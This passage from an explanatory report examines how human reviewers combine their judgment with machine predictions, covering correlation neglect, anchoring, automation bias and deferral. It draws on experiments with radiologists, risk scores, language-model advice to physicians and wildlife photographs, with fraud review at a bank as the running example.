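The first term, 1/T, is the error this person expects to have. The second is the additional error caused by the overlap.

### The model with numbers

Suppose the prior has a precision of 1, and the person and the machine each have a precision of 4. Either alone has an expected squared error of 1/5, or 0.20. A designer who assumes they have separate evidence would predict an error of 1/9, or 0.111, for the two together.

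If the person and the machine share half their cues, τ_new is 0.25/(0.25 − 0.0625), or 1.33, and an ideal user's error is 1/6.33, or 0.158. Clemen and Winkler's formula gives the same answer. When both parties are equally precise, λ is also the correlation between their errors. When λ is 0.5, they are therefore equivalent to 1.33 independent sources with a precision of 4 each. Their combined precision is 5.33, which equals the person's 4 plus the new 1.33.

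| Share of cues in common | Ideal user's error | Error with correlation neglect | Value of new information | Penalty for misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.089 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.158 | 0.160 | 0.042 | 0.003 |
| 90% | 0.192 | 0.200 | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| 100% | 0.200 | 0.210 | 0 | 0.010 |

At 50% overlap, correlation neglect barely affects the estimate. The designer expected the error to fall by 0.089, but it fell by about 0.040. Nearly all of this shortfall arises because the two parties have less separate evidence than the designer thought. Perfect reasoning could recover only 0.003 of the shortfall. Correlation neglect distorts the person's confidence more. They believe their expected squared error is 0.111 when it is 0.160, so they may not ask for another valuation when they should.

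At 90% overlap, the penalty cancels the value of the new information, and the person does no better than they would alone. Above 90%, seeing the machine's answer makes them do worse.

At 50% overlap, the machine's unshared cues have a precision of 2, but the ideal user in this model gains only 1.33 because they have just the two averages and can't subtract the shared cues one by one. A user who could see which cues the machine had relied on would gain the full 2 and have an error of 1/7, or 0.143. In this example, listing the evidence behind the machine's answer would help much more than correcting correlation neglect.

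A bank that uses the model to decide on human review needs to be careful about whose evidence λ describes. λ is the share of the machine's cues that the reviewer also has, but the value of review depends on the share of the reviewer's cues that the machine has. The two shares are equal only if the machine and the reviewer are equally precise. Suppose that the machine's precision is 8, the reviewer's is 4, and λ is 50%. The machine then has all of the reviewer's cues, so even an ideal reviewer cannot reduce its error of 1/9, or 0.111. A reviewer with correlation neglect raises the error to 0.124.

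Amin and colleagues argue that λ stays roughly constant as a machine improves, provided that it keeps using the same kind of evidence. A better classifier that reads more of the same transaction records picks up familiar and unfamiliar cues in about the same proportion as before. A classifier that gained access to the analysts' notes could have a very different overlap. If λ stays at 50% and the person's precision at 4, the machine alone becomes better than a person with correlation neglect once its precision passes about 6.2. They conclude that automation eventually becomes the better choice if machines improve and people's use of them doesn't. This assumes that people never learn to correct for the overlap and that the machine has access to enough cues to pass the threshold.

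The model shows what can go wrong but does not predict what will happen in any particular workplace. It deals with estimates of a quantity, while a fraud analyst makes a yes-or-no decision. It also assumes that people know exactly how precise they and the machine are. Amin and colleagues leave measuring overlap in real settings to future work.

### An experiment with radiologists

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) tested how 227 professional radiologists used an AI's predictions. The radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients at Stanford's hospitals. The AI was CheXpert, a 2019 image classifier trained on 224,316 X-rays, which estimated the probability that a patient had each condition.

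Every radiologist saw the X-ray. The experiment varied whether they also saw the AI's probabilities, and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, such as the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI had only the X-ray, so only the radiologists could use the history. For each patient, the radiologists gave a probability for each condition and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up.

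The experiment had three versions, because radiologists differ greatly in skill and because people may remember a case they have already read:

- 159 radiologists each read 60 patients, 15 under each of the four combinations of information, and never saw the same patient twice.
- 33 radiologists in Vietnam read 60 patients under all four combinations, with at least two weeks between readings of the same patient.
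- 35 radiologists read 50 patients without the AI and then read the same patients again with it.

Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so Agarwal and colleagues asked five experienced chest specialists at another hospital to read every case with its history. They counted a condition as present if the average of the specialists' probability estimates was above 50%. The main results cover two broad categories, cloudy areas in the lungs and abnormalities of the heart and the centre of the chest.

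By this standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. It scored 0.85 on the usual measure of such accuracy, the area under the curve, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. An ideal combination of its predictions with the radiologists' own would have scored 0.88, so the radiologists' predictions contained some information that the AI's lacked.

Seeing the AI's predictions did not, on average, make the radiologists significantly more accurate, although it moved their probabilities 18.3% closer to the AI's. The clinical history did help, bringing their probabilities 4.0% closer to the specialists' verdict, a small but statistically significant gain.

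Gains and losses cancelled out in the average. Radiologists who saw the AI's prediction became more accurate when it predicted with high confidence that a condition was absent, but they became less accurate and made more wrong decisions than they did without it when its probability was in the middle of the range. The predictions helped radiologists who would otherwise have been unsure, but harmed the performance of those who would otherwise have been confident, usually rightly, that nothing was there.

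Agarwal and colleagues then estimated how the radiologists had combined the two sources. Their model works with log odds, the logarithm of the probability that a condition is present divided by the probability that it is absent:

log odds with the AI = b × (evidence from the AI) + d × (log odds without the AI)

An ideal user has b and d both equal to 1, and counts as evidence only what the AI's prediction adds to their own reading. In the version that best fitted the data, b was 0.26 and d was 0.88, so the radiologists gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of its proper weight and their own nearly full weight. In that version, they also judged the AI's evidence as if they hadn't already seen the X-ray. Versions in which they allowed for the overlap fitted significantly worse. The radiologists therefore under-used the AI and also neglected the overlap between its information and their own.

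### How people can under-use a machine and over-count it

These two findings are compatible, even though double-counting suggests giving the machine too much influence. People can neglect correlation by treating the machine's evidence as independent of their own, and still under-use that evidence by adjusting their judgment too little in response.

Suppose 10% of patients have a condition, and the AI gives one patient a 30% probability of having it. On its own, this is a reason for concern, because it is three times the usual rate and multiplies the odds of the condition by about 3.9. But suppose a radiologist has already studied the X-ray, seen the same cloudy patch that raised the AI's estimate above 10%, and put the probability at 40%. The AI's 30% is then mildly reassuring, because it also takes the patch into account but is lower than the radiologist's estimate. If 30% of past patients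 with this pair of estimates had the condition, the radiologist should lower the estimate to 30%.

A radiologist who neglected the overlap and gave the AI's evidence full weight would raise their estimate to 72%. If they instead gave that evidence a weight of 0.26 and their own view full weight, they would raise it to 49%. In the second case they under-use the AI, because they move much less than the evidence, as they understand it, would justify. They also move in the wrong direction, because they count the cloudy patch twice.

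These numbers are invented, but the radiologists behaved similarly. When the AI's probability was between 20% and 60%, the radiologists gave higher probabilities on average with the AI than without it, whereas an ideal user would have given lower ones.

The example also explains why confident predictions helped. If the AI puts the probability at 1%, that is evidence against the condition whether or not the radiologist allows for the overlap. The radiologist moves in the right direction, and giving the prediction little weight makes them less likely to go too far. Correlation neglect can leave someone worse off than they would be without the AI, but Agarwal and colleagues show that under-use alone can't, because it only stops them short of the right answer.

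The case for correlation neglect in this experiment is good but indirect. Nobody can observe what a radiologist takes from an X-ray, so Agarwal and colleagues inferred it from the probabilities the radiologists gave without the AI. If those probabilities left out something that the radiologist and the AI had both noticed, the estimates would be off. The researchers had also preregistered their main comparisons but not this analysis. They did test some other explanations. For example, the radiologists lowered their probabilities when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, which they wouldn't have done if fear of lawsuits made them respond only to predictions that raised their suspicions.

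People seem to under-use AI for different reasons in different kinds of work. In an interview with Krass (2025) for *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings*, Moehring compared the radiologists with human fact-checkers in another of his studies, who sometimes overrode an AI that gave a statement a 95% chance of being true. The fact-checkers mostly overrated their own information, while the radiologists were about right about theirs but underrated the AI's. Both studies used AI that classifies cases and gives a probability. Moehring said it is harder to tell whether people use generative AI well, because there is no comparable ideal to measure them against.

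In an expected-cost model, it is easy to confuse the improvement a reviewer's extra information makes possible with the improvement the reviewer achieves. The radiology experiment separates the two. The radiologists had information that the AI lacked, and combining it ideally with the AI's predictions would have been more accurate than either alone. But on average, the radiologists achieved none of that improvement when they saw the predictions. About 48% of them did become more accurate with the AI, so a hospital might find reviewers who do better, but it would have to test them with the AI as well as without it.

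### Testing whether reviewers add information

Human review can help most where people learn things that never reach the machine. A worker on a child-welfare hotline may hear hesitation in a caller's voice, or a detail that has no place in the database used to calculate a risk score. For *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) worked with the Department of Human Services in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, to study decisions that people made when some of the algorithm's scores were wrong.

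According to a summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*, after the county introduced the software, a larger share of the referrals that workers selected for further attention led to services. This result is encouraging because it comes from real decisions by workers who kept the authority to disagree with the score. The summary concludes that people and software together did better than either would have done alone.

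The rise in precision suggests that the workers did better with the software than without it, although other things may have changed at the county over the same period. It can't show that they did better than the software would have done alone, because people made the decisions both before and after the software was introduced. Precision also leaves out the referrals that workers turned away, where a mistake could mean leaving a child in danger. Even if decisions did improve, the rise in precision wouldn't show whether the improvement came mostly from the scores or from what the workers heard on the phone.

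Scores known to be wrong allow a more direct test. If a bank discovers that its classifier malfunctioned for a month, it can compare how often analysts overrode the wrong outputs with how often they overrode the right ones. Analysts who had no information beyond the output would override both equally often. A large difference would show that they had used other evidence, although a working classifier might have that evidence too. For example, if the malfunction had wiped the customer's address from the classifier's input, analysts could catch the resulting errors by reading the address. They would be a useful safeguard against malfunctions, but the bank couldn't expect them to catch as many errors once the classifier was working again.

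Amin and colleagues describe another approach, from a 2024 paper by Alur, Raghavan and Shah. It finds groups of cases that either the human or the model can't tell apart, then uses the other's predictions within those groups. Suppose a bank has 200 alerts that look identical to its classifier, 40% of them fraudulent, and analysts working alone mark 100 as suspicious. If 55 of those 100 turn out to be fraudulent, compared with 25 of the other 100, the analysts must be using information that the classifier lacks. If the figure is about 40 in both groups, their judgment adds nothing on these alerts, however accurate they are overall.

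The result depends on what "identical" means. If the alerts only have the same score, analysts may be using information in the record that the classifier uses poorly, and a better classifier could remove their advantage. If the alerts have the same inputs, no classifier could separate them without new data, so analysts who can tell them apart must have another source of information. The bank also needs to know which of the flagged payments were fraudulent, but it may never find out for those it blocked.

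In the radiology experiment, Agarwal and colleagues made a version of this comparison by sorting the cases into five bands according to the AI's probability. Within each band, radiologists who hadn't seen the AI's prediction still gave higher probabilities to patients who had the condition than to those who didn't. The bands are 20 percentage points wide, so part of the difference could come from information the AI had also used. The ideal combination's score of 0.88, against the AI's 0.85, is better evidence that the radiologists had additional information, and it shows that the gain from it was modest.

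People don't always use the information available to them. Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2024), in *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration*, propose measuring what people add as the improvement that an ideal decision-maker would gain from seeing their decisions along with the AI's predictions. They applied a related measure to an experiment in which people judged whether videos were genuine or faked. Of the seven features they examined, a flickering face, which everyone could see on the screen, was the one that people working without AI used least and the AI used best. After participants saw the AI's predictions, their decisions reflected the flicker somewhat better, but still much less well than the predictions did.

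A bank that only lists what its analysts can look up will therefore tend to overestimate what they contribute. It has to look at their decisions, and it should use the ones they made before seeing the classifier's answer, because later ones may partly repeat that answer.

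## How seeing the machine's answer changes the reviewer's judgment

Seeing the classifier's answer before they decide can change what analysts look for, how long they look and what they conclude.

### From the machine's answer to the reviewer's

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the best-known demonstration of anchoring in 1974. *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?* (Collins, 2025) describes how they spun a wheel rigged to stop at either 10 or 65. They asked people whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below that number, and then to estimate the percentage. People who saw 10 estimated 25%, and people who saw 65 estimated 45%. A common explanation is that people start from the number they have just seen and move away from it only until they reach a plausible answer, so their estimate stays too close to the starting number.

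Anchoring affects professionals too. In 2006, Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack had judges throw rigged dice before choosing a sentence for a shoplifter. Judges who threw a low number gave an average of five months, compared with eight months for those who threw a high number.

An analyst might treat a fraud score in the same way. Suppose the classifier gives a payment an 80% chance of being fraudulent, and the analyst would have said 30% after reading only the record. The analyst starts from 80%, lowers the estimate for each reassuring detail, and stops at 55% because that no longer seems clearly too high. If the bank blocks payments above 50%, the analyst will block a payment they would have released without seeing the score.

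When the machine's answer is just "fraud" or "legitimate", the reviewer has no number to adjust. Collins points out that people may then accept the answer unless they see a clear reason not to. An experiment that records only whether people agreed with the machine can't distinguish this from anchoring.

A reviewer who sees the machine's answer first may stop looking too soon, because they can accept it when nothing obviously contradicts it instead of gathering enough evidence to reach their own. *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol et al., 2023) cites research on mammography software that showed its marks from the start of the reading. Radiologists read faster with the marks than without them, but missed more cancers.

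Disagreeing with the machine is also often more work than agreeing. An analyst can accept its answer with one click, but rejecting it may require finding the right answer and explaining the change.

### When following the machine is reasonable

Anchoring and automation bias overlap, but anchoring can improve a decision because it pulls the reviewer towards the right answer whenever the machine is right. Automation bias is always a mistake, in which the reviewer either follows a wrong output or misses something the machine failed to flag, despite evidence to the contrary. Justified reliance, which means giving the machine's answer the weight it deserves, also leads to some wrong decisions because any imperfect machine will occasionally mislead even a sensible user.

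Collins argues that researchers sometimes mistake justified reliance for bias. His main example is a 2022 study by Rastogi and colleagues, in which online workers used a model's advice to predict whether students would pass a class. The researchers told the workers the model was 85% accurate and chose 15 practice examples that matched that figure. In the 36 test cases, its accuracy was 58%, partly because the researchers had reversed eight of its predictions. They treated following the reversed predictions as a sign of anchoring. Collins replies that the workers had good reason to trust the model, and that using information isn't a bias just because the information turns out to be bad.

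A calculation supports him. Suppose a worker alone is right 65% of the time and makes errors independently of the model. If the model is 85% accurate, it would be right in about 75% of their disagreements, so the worker should usually adopt its answer. If it is 58% accurate, that share falls to 43%, and the worker should usually keep their own answer. Everything the researchers had told and shown the workers suggested that they should usually adopt the model's answer.

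Collins also thinks that people more often adjust too much than too little. He reanalysed an experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues in which people could alter a model's forecasts. Those who could change ten forecasts made them less accurate on average, and those who could move each forecast only slightly made no real difference to accuracy.

An expected-cost model assigns the same cost to a missed error whether or not the analyst's trust in the classifier was reasonable. But the reason for that trust matters for predicting what analysts will do next. Correcting an overstated accuracy figure should help if the figure is why they trust the classifier, but it may not help if they are anchoring on the classifier's answer.

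### Telling the two apart

A high rate of agreement is weak evidence that reviewers are deferring to the machine. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) report in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* that Catalan officials disagree only 3.2% of the time with RisCanvi, software that predicts whether prisoners will reoffend. Yet only 18% of the prisoners it rates as high risk do reoffend. The officials could be showing automation bias, but they might also agree so often because most ratings are low and correct, or because they have no better basis for a decision.

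Researchers can measure how much the machine's answer influences people by changing the answer while keeping the case the same. Any difference in people's judgments must then come from the answer. This doesn't show whether the influence is excessive, because anyone who believes the answer is genuine should take it into account.

Researchers can also record a person's judgment before showing them the machine's answer, then count how many right judgments the answer overturned and how many wrong ones it corrected. Or they can vary whether people see the answer first or last. Someone who treats the answer purely as evidence should reach the same conclusion either way. If people end up closer to the answer when they see it first, the extra movement is anchoring.

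To determine how much weight the machine's answer deserved, researchers also need to know how accurate the machine is and how much its evidence overlaps with the reviewer's. Agarwal and colleagues estimated both in their experiment with radiologists.

### A model of adopted answers

Let c₀ and w₀ be the catch rate and wrong-override rate of a reviewer who decides without seeing the machine's answer. When the reviewer does see it, they sometimes adopt it in place of the different answer they would have given. Let a be the share of would-be catches lost in this way, and p the share of wrong overrides prevented:

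c = (1 − a) × c₀

w = (1 − p) × w₀

Seeing the answer therefore lowers the number of errors only if the wrong overrides it prevents outnumber the catches it costs:

(1 − e) × p × w₀ > e × a × c₀

If the reviewer can't tell when the machine is right, a and p are equal. The error rate after review is then (1 − a) × h + a × e, which lies between the reviewer's own error rate, h, and the machine's, e. The table shows the results for an analyst with an error rate of 10% who adopts the classifier's answer in 30% of the cases where they would have disagreed.

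| Classifier alone | Analyst who doesn't see the answer | Analyst who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 8.5% |
| 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 20% | 10% | 13% |

Anchoring of this kind helps when the machine is better than the reviewer and hurts when it is worse, but it can't make the two together better than either alone. For the pair to do better than both, p has to be larger than a, so the reviewer must be more likely to defer to the machine when it is right than when it is wrong.

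The bank in the first worked example assumed an extreme version of this. It expected a catch rate of 90% and a wrong-override rate of only 2% from analysts who err on 10% of alerts, which in effect set a to zero and p to 80%. The analysts would follow the classifier in four fifths of the cases where their own answer was wrong, and never when their own answer was right. If p stayed at 80%, the saving from review would disappear once a passed about 58%, because the catch rate would fall below the break-even point of 38%.

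Rastogi and colleagues' second experiment fits the version with equal shares. The model was weaker, about 60% accurate, which is roughly how accurate people were working alone. Collins notes that, compared with unaided workers, those who saw the model's advice did better when it was right and worse when it was wrong, and that the two effects roughly cancelled out. Measures that made workers less likely to follow wrong advice also made them less likely to follow right advice.

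### Altered risk scores

COMPAS is software that many American courts use to predict whether a defendant will commit another crime. In one online experiment, participants rated the risk posed by 40 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. Researchers showed one group COMPAS scores lowered by three points and the other group scores raised by three, within limits of 0 and 10. Participants' ratings averaged 3.88 with the low scores and 5.96 with the high ones. The two versions of each score differed by at most six points, so the average rating shifted by at least a third of the difference between them.

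Both groups rated the same defendants, so differences between cases can't explain the gap. The participants didn't know the scores were false, so some of the shift in their ratings was reasonable. But an earlier experiment by the same researchers makes the shift harder to defend as good use of information. Participants without scores correctly predicted who would reoffend 54.2% of the time, and those with real scores did so 51.0% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. COMPAS was right 65.0% of the time, so participants would have been more accurate if they had always followed it.

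### Radiologists with wrong suggestions

In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues tested how radiologists respond to wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports that 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms on the standard scale for suspected breast cancer. They saw a suggested grade for each mammogram and believed it came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made the grades up. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists graded correctly.

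| Radiologists' experience | Right suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The drop overstates the harm of wrong suggestions because it compares them with right suggestions instead of with no suggestions. If both sets of mammograms were equally difficult, and radiologists adopted right and wrong suggestions equally often, the inexperienced group would have been right on about 49% of mammograms without help. Half of the 60-point gap would then be the benefit of right suggestions, and the other half the harm of wrong ones. Under the same assumptions, the very experienced group would have been right on about 72% unaided, and would have adopted suggestions 37% of the time, compared with 60% for the inexperienced group. If the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions were harder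 than the rest, that difficulty would explain part of the gap.

Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, avoided this problem by having the same radiologists read the same cases with and without AI. Six radiologists read 90 chest X-rays four times, at least a month apart, and decided whether each patient needed a CT scan for possible lung cancer. They had no AI the first time, and in the other three sessions they saw "normal" or "abnormal" results that the researchers had prepared, including four missed cancers and eight false alarms. The findings cover only five radiologists because the sixth suspected the study's true purpose.

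On the four X-rays where the AI missed a cancer, the radiologists missed it 2.7% of the time without AI and between 20.7% and 33.0% of the time with it. On the eight X-rays where the AI raised a false alarm, the radiologists' false-alarm rate rose from 51.4% without AI to between 80.5% and 86.0% with it. When the AI was right, they were more accurate with it than without it. The researchers had correctly told them that the AI's area under the curve, a measure of accuracy, was above 0.85, whereas the workers in Rastogi and colleagues' study had received an inflated figure.

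Radiologists missed the smallest share of cancers when the AI drew a box around each area it flagged as suspicious. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that the boxes saved effort, which left radiologists more attention for the X-rays without boxes. False alarms were slightly more common when radiologists believed that the AI's result would stay in the patient's file (86.0%) than when they believed it would not (80.5%). This suggests that doctors may also agree with a machine because they fear a lawsuit if they overrule it on the record.

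These percentages come from only 20 readings per session (five radiologists each reading four X-rays), and the uncertainty range for the 33.0% figure runs from 21.5% to 46.9%. The session without AI always came first, so anything else that changed over the following months could have affected the comparison. All six radiologists also worked with the researchers and are listed among the paper's authors.

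Two other mammogram experiments found similar losses when software failed to mark a cancer. In an older one by Alberdi and colleagues, which Bernstein and colleagues describe, readers without the software recognized 46% of the cancers it had missed, while a separate group using it recognized 21%. In a 2026 experiment that Sánchez describes, ten British screening readers examined 60 mammograms with and without AI while a camera tracked their eyes. The median share they detected of the cancers the AI missed fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Their eye movements changed only when the prompts were wrong, which suggests that a missing mark can alter how people search an image.

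### Deciding before or after seeing the answer

Agudo and colleagues tested whether it matters if people judge a case before or after seeing an AI's verdict. They asked 150 people in Spain to judge how likely three defendants were to be guilty, from witness statements that all pointed the same way. A fictitious AI gave the right verdict in the first two cases and the wrong one in the third. One group recorded a judgment before seeing the AI's verdict, then confirmed or changed that verdict. The other group saw the AI's verdict first, confirmed or changed it, and then recorded a judgment.

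In the third case, 66.2% of those who judged first were right, compared with 36.8% of those who had already seen the wrong verdict. But once the first group saw the verdict and had to confirm or change it, only 43.2% gave the right answer. At the same stage, 34.2% of the other group did, and the difference was not statistically significant.

Most of the people who went wrong did not accept the AI's verdict. Only 25 of the 150 did, while another 67 chose "medium", the option between the AI's verdict and the one the witnesses supported. Choosing "medium" is consistent with incomplete adjustment from an anchor, but it is also a sensible response when evidence conflicts with a source that had been right twice.

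In a second experiment, 260 people judged nine cases on a scale from 0 to 100. When the statements pointed to innocence and the AI to guilt, people who judged first averaged 18.1, and those who had already seen the AI's verdict averaged 28.2. When the statements pointed to guilt and the AI to innocence, the averages were 79.8 and 70.8. The wrong verdict moved judgments by nine or ten points. Once both groups had seen the verdict, their accuracy was again almost the same, with about 30% of each group right in all three cases where the AI was wrong.

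The wrong verdict clearly influenced people, but these results offer little support for anchoring in the narrow sense. If seeing the verdict first had a special effect, people who saw it first should have ended up clearly less accurate than those who saw it after making up their minds. The verdict seems to have been almost as persuasive to the second group.

Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, also recorded first judgments. They asked 94 student and qualified radiographers to look for injuries or disease in X-rays of arms and hands, then showed them the AI's heatmap and diagnosis. The AI was a real system, but it was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations. Its feedback generally improved accuracy, except when the AI was wrong or when students looked at examinations that did show injury or disease.

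### Time pressure and experience

If people stop adjusting too early, they should stay closer to the machine's answer when they have less time. Rastogi and colleagues gave workers between 10 and 25 seconds per case, and those with more time were more likely to reject the reversed predictions. Collins considers this weak evidence because it depends on one barely significant test and the researchers had not preregistered their analysis.

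Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, tested time pressure on professionals. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with a working AI's estimates. The experts had limited time for half of the images. Researchers often measure the influence of such advice as:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (machine's estimate − first estimate)

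If an expert first estimates 20%, the AI estimates 40% and the expert's final estimate is 30%, the expert has moved halfway toward the AI's answer, so the weight on the AI's estimate is 0.5. Using a related statistical model, Rosbach and colleagues found that the AI's estimate influenced the final answer nearly as much as the expert's own first estimate. Its influence was greater under time pressure. Experts with more experience, and those who had been more confident when working alone, relied on it less.

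The AI improved the estimates overall. But in about 7% of all estimates made with it, an expert who had first been on the correct side of a 25% threshold used in genetic testing followed the AI to the wrong side. Time pressure made these errors larger but not more common. The 7% is a share of all estimates, including many where the AI was right, so the share of possible catches lost is higher. For example, if the AI was on the wrong side for 20% of images, and the experts alone would have been right on 80% of those, they could have caught the AI's error in 16% of all estimates. Losing 7% of all estimates would then mean losing about 44% of the possible catches.

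It is less clear whether the experts were biased, since equal weight is about right for two equally accurate estimates. Some of the AI's apparent influence could also come from the experts looking at the image again. An expert who ignored the AI but studied the image more carefully would tend to move closer to the truth, and therefore closer to the AI's estimate whenever it was roughly right. Measuring this effect would require a second reading without the AI, which the experiment didn't include.

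### The effort of correcting, and sceptical reviewers

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested the effect of effort in an experiment with 2,784 online participants. Each participant checked ten figures for greenhouse gas emissions, which an AI had supposedly taken from tables in company reports. Half only had to say whether each figure was right. The others also had to type in the correct figure for any they said was wrong.

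Participants who had to type a correction flagged fewer figures and let more errors through. They also rejected fewer correct figures, so their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%, though the difference disappeared after statistical adjustment. In the model's terms, the extra effort raised both a and p. A bank that measured only the catch rate would conclude that requiring a typed correction did harm, while one that measured only wrong overrides would conclude that it helped.

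Participants caught 82% of figures with mistyped digits, but only 31% of those that broke a rule for what counts as emissions. Neither a bonus for accuracy nor seeing three wrong figures at the start made a meaningful difference.

About 1,230 of the participants had answered questions about their attitudes to AI a week earlier. Those who were more sceptical missed fewer errors and were more accurate overall, but they also rejected more correct figures. Their advantage in accuracy may not carry over to a more reliable machine, because four of the seven figures Beck and colleagues used to measure accuracy were wrong. Even a participant who flagged extra figures at random would have been right more often than not. If only 10% of the figures had been wrong, nine out of ten random flags would have been mistakes.

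The participants also came with their own attitudes, so something else about the sceptics might explain their results. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues tried to create different attitudes by randomly assigning radiologists to watch a video about the strengths of medical AI, its weaknesses or both, or no video. In a second experiment, other radiologists received different amounts of explanation for the AI's suggestions. Across both experiments, 92 radiologists examined 15 pairs of mammograms, and 8 of the 30 suggestions were wrong. The radiologists tended to follow right and wrong suggestions alike, whatever they had watched or read. A short warning evidently doesn't make people behave like the sceptics whom Beck and colleagues observed.

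### Physicians advised by language models

A language model can give physicians a diagnosis with reasons, which takes longer to check than a mark on an X-ray. In a randomized trial that Qazi and colleagues published in 2026, 44 physicians worked through six written cases and could choose to consult a language model's suggestions. One group received the suggestions unchanged. For the other group, the researchers planted serious errors in the suggestions for three cases. Sánchez reports that the second group reasoned less accurately, even though every physician had completed a 20-hour course on using AI.

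Random assignment makes this a better test than comparing easy cases with hard ones, because both groups saw the same six cases. But both groups received suggestions, so the trial can't distinguish the harm of wrong advice from the loss of right advice. It also can't show whether the course helped, because every physician had taken it.

Physicians can also stick too closely to their own first idea. In a 2024 trial of 50 physicians by Goh and colleagues, those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on written cases and those without it scored 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The researchers suggested that some physicians had anchored on their initial diagnoses and dismissed correct suggestions, but they didn't test this.

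Wrong advice can mislead reviewers whether it is attributed to a machine or a person. Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, labeled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert, and it reduced their accuracy by a similar amount.

### How large the loss is

Some of these experiments let us estimate *a*, because people judged the same cases with and without the machine's wrong answer. The last column shows the fall in right answers as a share of the right answers people gave without the machine.

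| Cases where the machine was wrong | Right without its answer | Right with its answer | Catches lost (a) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms, missed cancers (Alberdi and colleagues) | 46% | 21% | 54% |
| Mammograms, missed cancers (eye-tracking experiment) | 71% | 39% | 45% |
| Chest X-rays, missed cancers (Bernstein and colleagues) | 97.3% | 67.0–79.3% | 18–31% |
| Chest X-rays, false alarms (Bernstein and colleagues) | 48.6% | 14.0–19.5% | 60–71% |
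| Criminal cases, first experiment (Agudo and colleagues) | 66.2% | 36.8% | 44% |

The chest X-ray results suggest that people give up more of their right answers on cases they find difficult. Without AI, they were nearly always right about the cancers it missed, but only about half the time about its false alarms. The comparison rests on only 12 X-rays, but the pattern would matter for deferral because machines tend to defer cases that people also find hard.

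A bank could not safely apply any of the table's values to its own analysts. In most of the experiments, researchers planted the wrong answers in cases they had chosen, and no patient or customer was harmed by a mistake. The machines were also wrong unusually often. Agudo and colleagues' fictitious AI was wrong in a third of cases, and 12 of the last 40 suggestions in Dratsch and colleagues' study were wrong, far more often than Sánchez says is usual for systems in clinical use.

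A lower machine error rate could raise or lower a. Reviewers who rarely see a mistake may check less carefully, which would raise a. The remaining mistakes may also be easier or harder for a person to spot, depending on which ones the machine's developers have removed.

Anchoring also becomes more beneficial as machines improve, because there are more correct answers that reviewers could wrongly override for every error they could catch. Experiments with many planted errors are useful for studying how reviewers miss errors, but they greatly underrepresent the wrong overrides that seeing the machine's answer would prevent in ordinary use.

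## What happens when the machine defers a case to a person

When a classifier passes an alert to an analyst without giving an answer, it can still change how often the analyst is right. Analysts often know that an alert reached them because the classifier was unsure, and deferral also changes the mix of alerts they see. An expected-cost model leaves out both effects because it assumes that an analyst with no answer to anchor on will handle the alert as if the classifier didn't exist.

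### Four messages about the same photographs

Bondi and colleagues tested this assumption with their wildlife photographs, taken by motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti. Their classifier scored how likely each photograph was to contain an animal. The system deferred photographs with scores in a middle range, where past labels suggested that people would do better. The researchers estimated that deferring only these photographs, about 1% of the total, would cut the human work from 302 hours a month to about 3. The classifier was right on 97.8% of the photographs it kept but only 57.7% of those it deferred.

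The researchers then recruited 198 people online and asked each to judge 80 deferred photographs. Each person saw 20 photographs with no message, 20 with a notice that the model had deferred, 20 with the model's prediction, and 20 with both. The researchers chose the photographs so that the model was right on exactly half.

| Message | People's accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 58.4% |
| Deferral notice only | 61.9% |
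| Prediction only | about 56.5% |
| Both | about 59% |

Bondi and colleagues report the first two figures directly, and the other two can be calculated from averages they give. The deferral notice raised accuracy by 3.5 percentage points, while showing the prediction reduced accuracy.

All four figures are far below the 96.1% that individual volunteers had achieved on the project's photographs in general. A designer who relied on that average would have expected people to beat the model by 46 percentage points on these 80 photographs, but they beat it by about 8 points with no message and 12 with the notice. The difficulty of deferred photographs probably explains much of the shortfall, but the participants were also newcomers with only brief training.

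Bondi and colleagues suggest that the notice helped because people inferred that the photograph was difficult and concentrated harder. They couldn't check this because they didn't record how long people spent on each photograph. Participants may also have looked less carefully when there was no notice, taking its absence as a sign that the photograph was easy. They had read about deferral, but nobody told them that the model had deferred all 80 photographs. In a working system, every photograph in the reviewer's queue would have been deferred, so the notice might make less difference.

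Two experts who worked with the Serengeti photographs took the same test and also did better with the notice. Bondi and colleagues nevertheless doubt that their specific results will hold for other tasks or levels of expertise.

### Why showing the prediction did more harm than good

People and the model tended to find the same photographs difficult. Without the prediction, people were right on 66.3% of the photographs that the model got right, but on only 50.5% of those it got wrong, which is no better than guessing.

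This overlap limits how much a correct prediction can help. With no message, 69.6% of people's answers matched the model's when it was right, so the prediction could correct only the other 30.4%. When the model was wrong, 44.9% of answers matched, leaving 55.1% that the prediction could make wrong.

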